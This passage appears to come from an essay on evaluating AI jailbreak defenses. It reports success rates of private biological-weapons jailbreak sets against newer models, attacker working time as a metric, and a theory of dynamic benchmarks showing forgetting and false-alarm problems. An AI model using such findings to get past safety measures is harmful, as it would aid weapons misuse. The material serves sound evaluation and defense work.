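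The models in the July results also already have successors. In November, Gray Swan tested newer models with its private set of jailbreaks about biological weapons. A single attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's model again did better than Google's, but by a factor of about two, compared with fifty or more on the leaderboard. The tests measure different things, and a small difference in success per attempt can become a large difference in the cost of a reliable break.

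Other evaluators measure the attacker's working time. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The speaker attributes the improvement to companies' targeted investment in defenses, not to more capable models. Working time is a natural measure for human attackers, but it doesn't solve the problem of a changing attacker. Experts get faster with practice, so the defense may have improved even if the time stays constant from one year to the next.

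### Does repeated renewal keep improving models?

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked a different question about renewed tests: if people keep collecting a model's failures and developers keep training on them, will the models keep getting better? They studied a simplified version of the procedure behind Adversarial NLI and Dynabench. In round t,

1. developers train a classifier hₜ on the current data Dₜ, with an error rate of at most ε;
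2. people find all the cases that hₜ gets wrong;
3. the next data set, Dₜ₊₁, mixes the starting data with the errors from every round so far.

The final system takes a majority vote among the classifiers, and the goal is a low error rate on a fixed distribution D that represents all cases of interest.

The first rounds help a lot. Suppose the starting data represent D well. The first classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of cases, and those errors make up half of the next data set. The second classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of that set, so it repeats at most a share 2ε of the first one's errors. Both are therefore wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. With three classifiers, a majority vote fails only where at least two are wrong, and its error rate is of order ε².

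But progress can stop there. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, the error rate in some situations stays at ε²/8 or above, which is about 0.1% if ε is 10%. The main reason is forgetting, in which a new classifier gets old cases wrong again. It can do this and still meet its target of ε because each round's errors make up a smaller share of the mix as errors from more rounds are added.

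This is a worst case, so the researchers also ran 100 simulations on a set of small images and 50 on a language task. The average error leveled off above zero, although a perfect classifier existed. A more complicated design, which runs the whole procedure three times and combines the results, can reduce the error to order ε³, but it requires nine rounds of data collection instead of three.

Wrong labels make things worse because no classifier can learn randomly labeled cases, so they keep turning up as errors and come to fill a large part of the data. Security tests have a similar problem with false alarms. If a judge catches every real success but also accepts 2% of failed attacks, and 40% of attacks really succeed, about 3% of the collected successes are false alarms. When only 1% of attacks really succeed, about two thirds of the collected successes are false alarms. Evaluators therefore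 have to check what they collect more carefully as defenses improve.

Several assumptions of the theory don't fit attackers. It treats the cases of interest as a fixed distribution and weights each error by how common it is. An attacker can go straight to the rare errors, so even an error rate of 0.1% may offer little protection. Attackers also change their methods when the defense changes, which no fixed distribution can represent. Human testers also don't find every error in a round, as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena showed.

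The theory assumes that every error is found, which is more optimistic than reality and so strengthens its negative result. Shirali and colleagues leave robustness to later work, and their theory concerns whether models improve, not whether scores from different years are comparable. Forgetting seems most relevant to security. A developer who trains each new model mostly on the latest attacks may let old ones start working again, and testing on a fixed dataset is the easiest way to find out.
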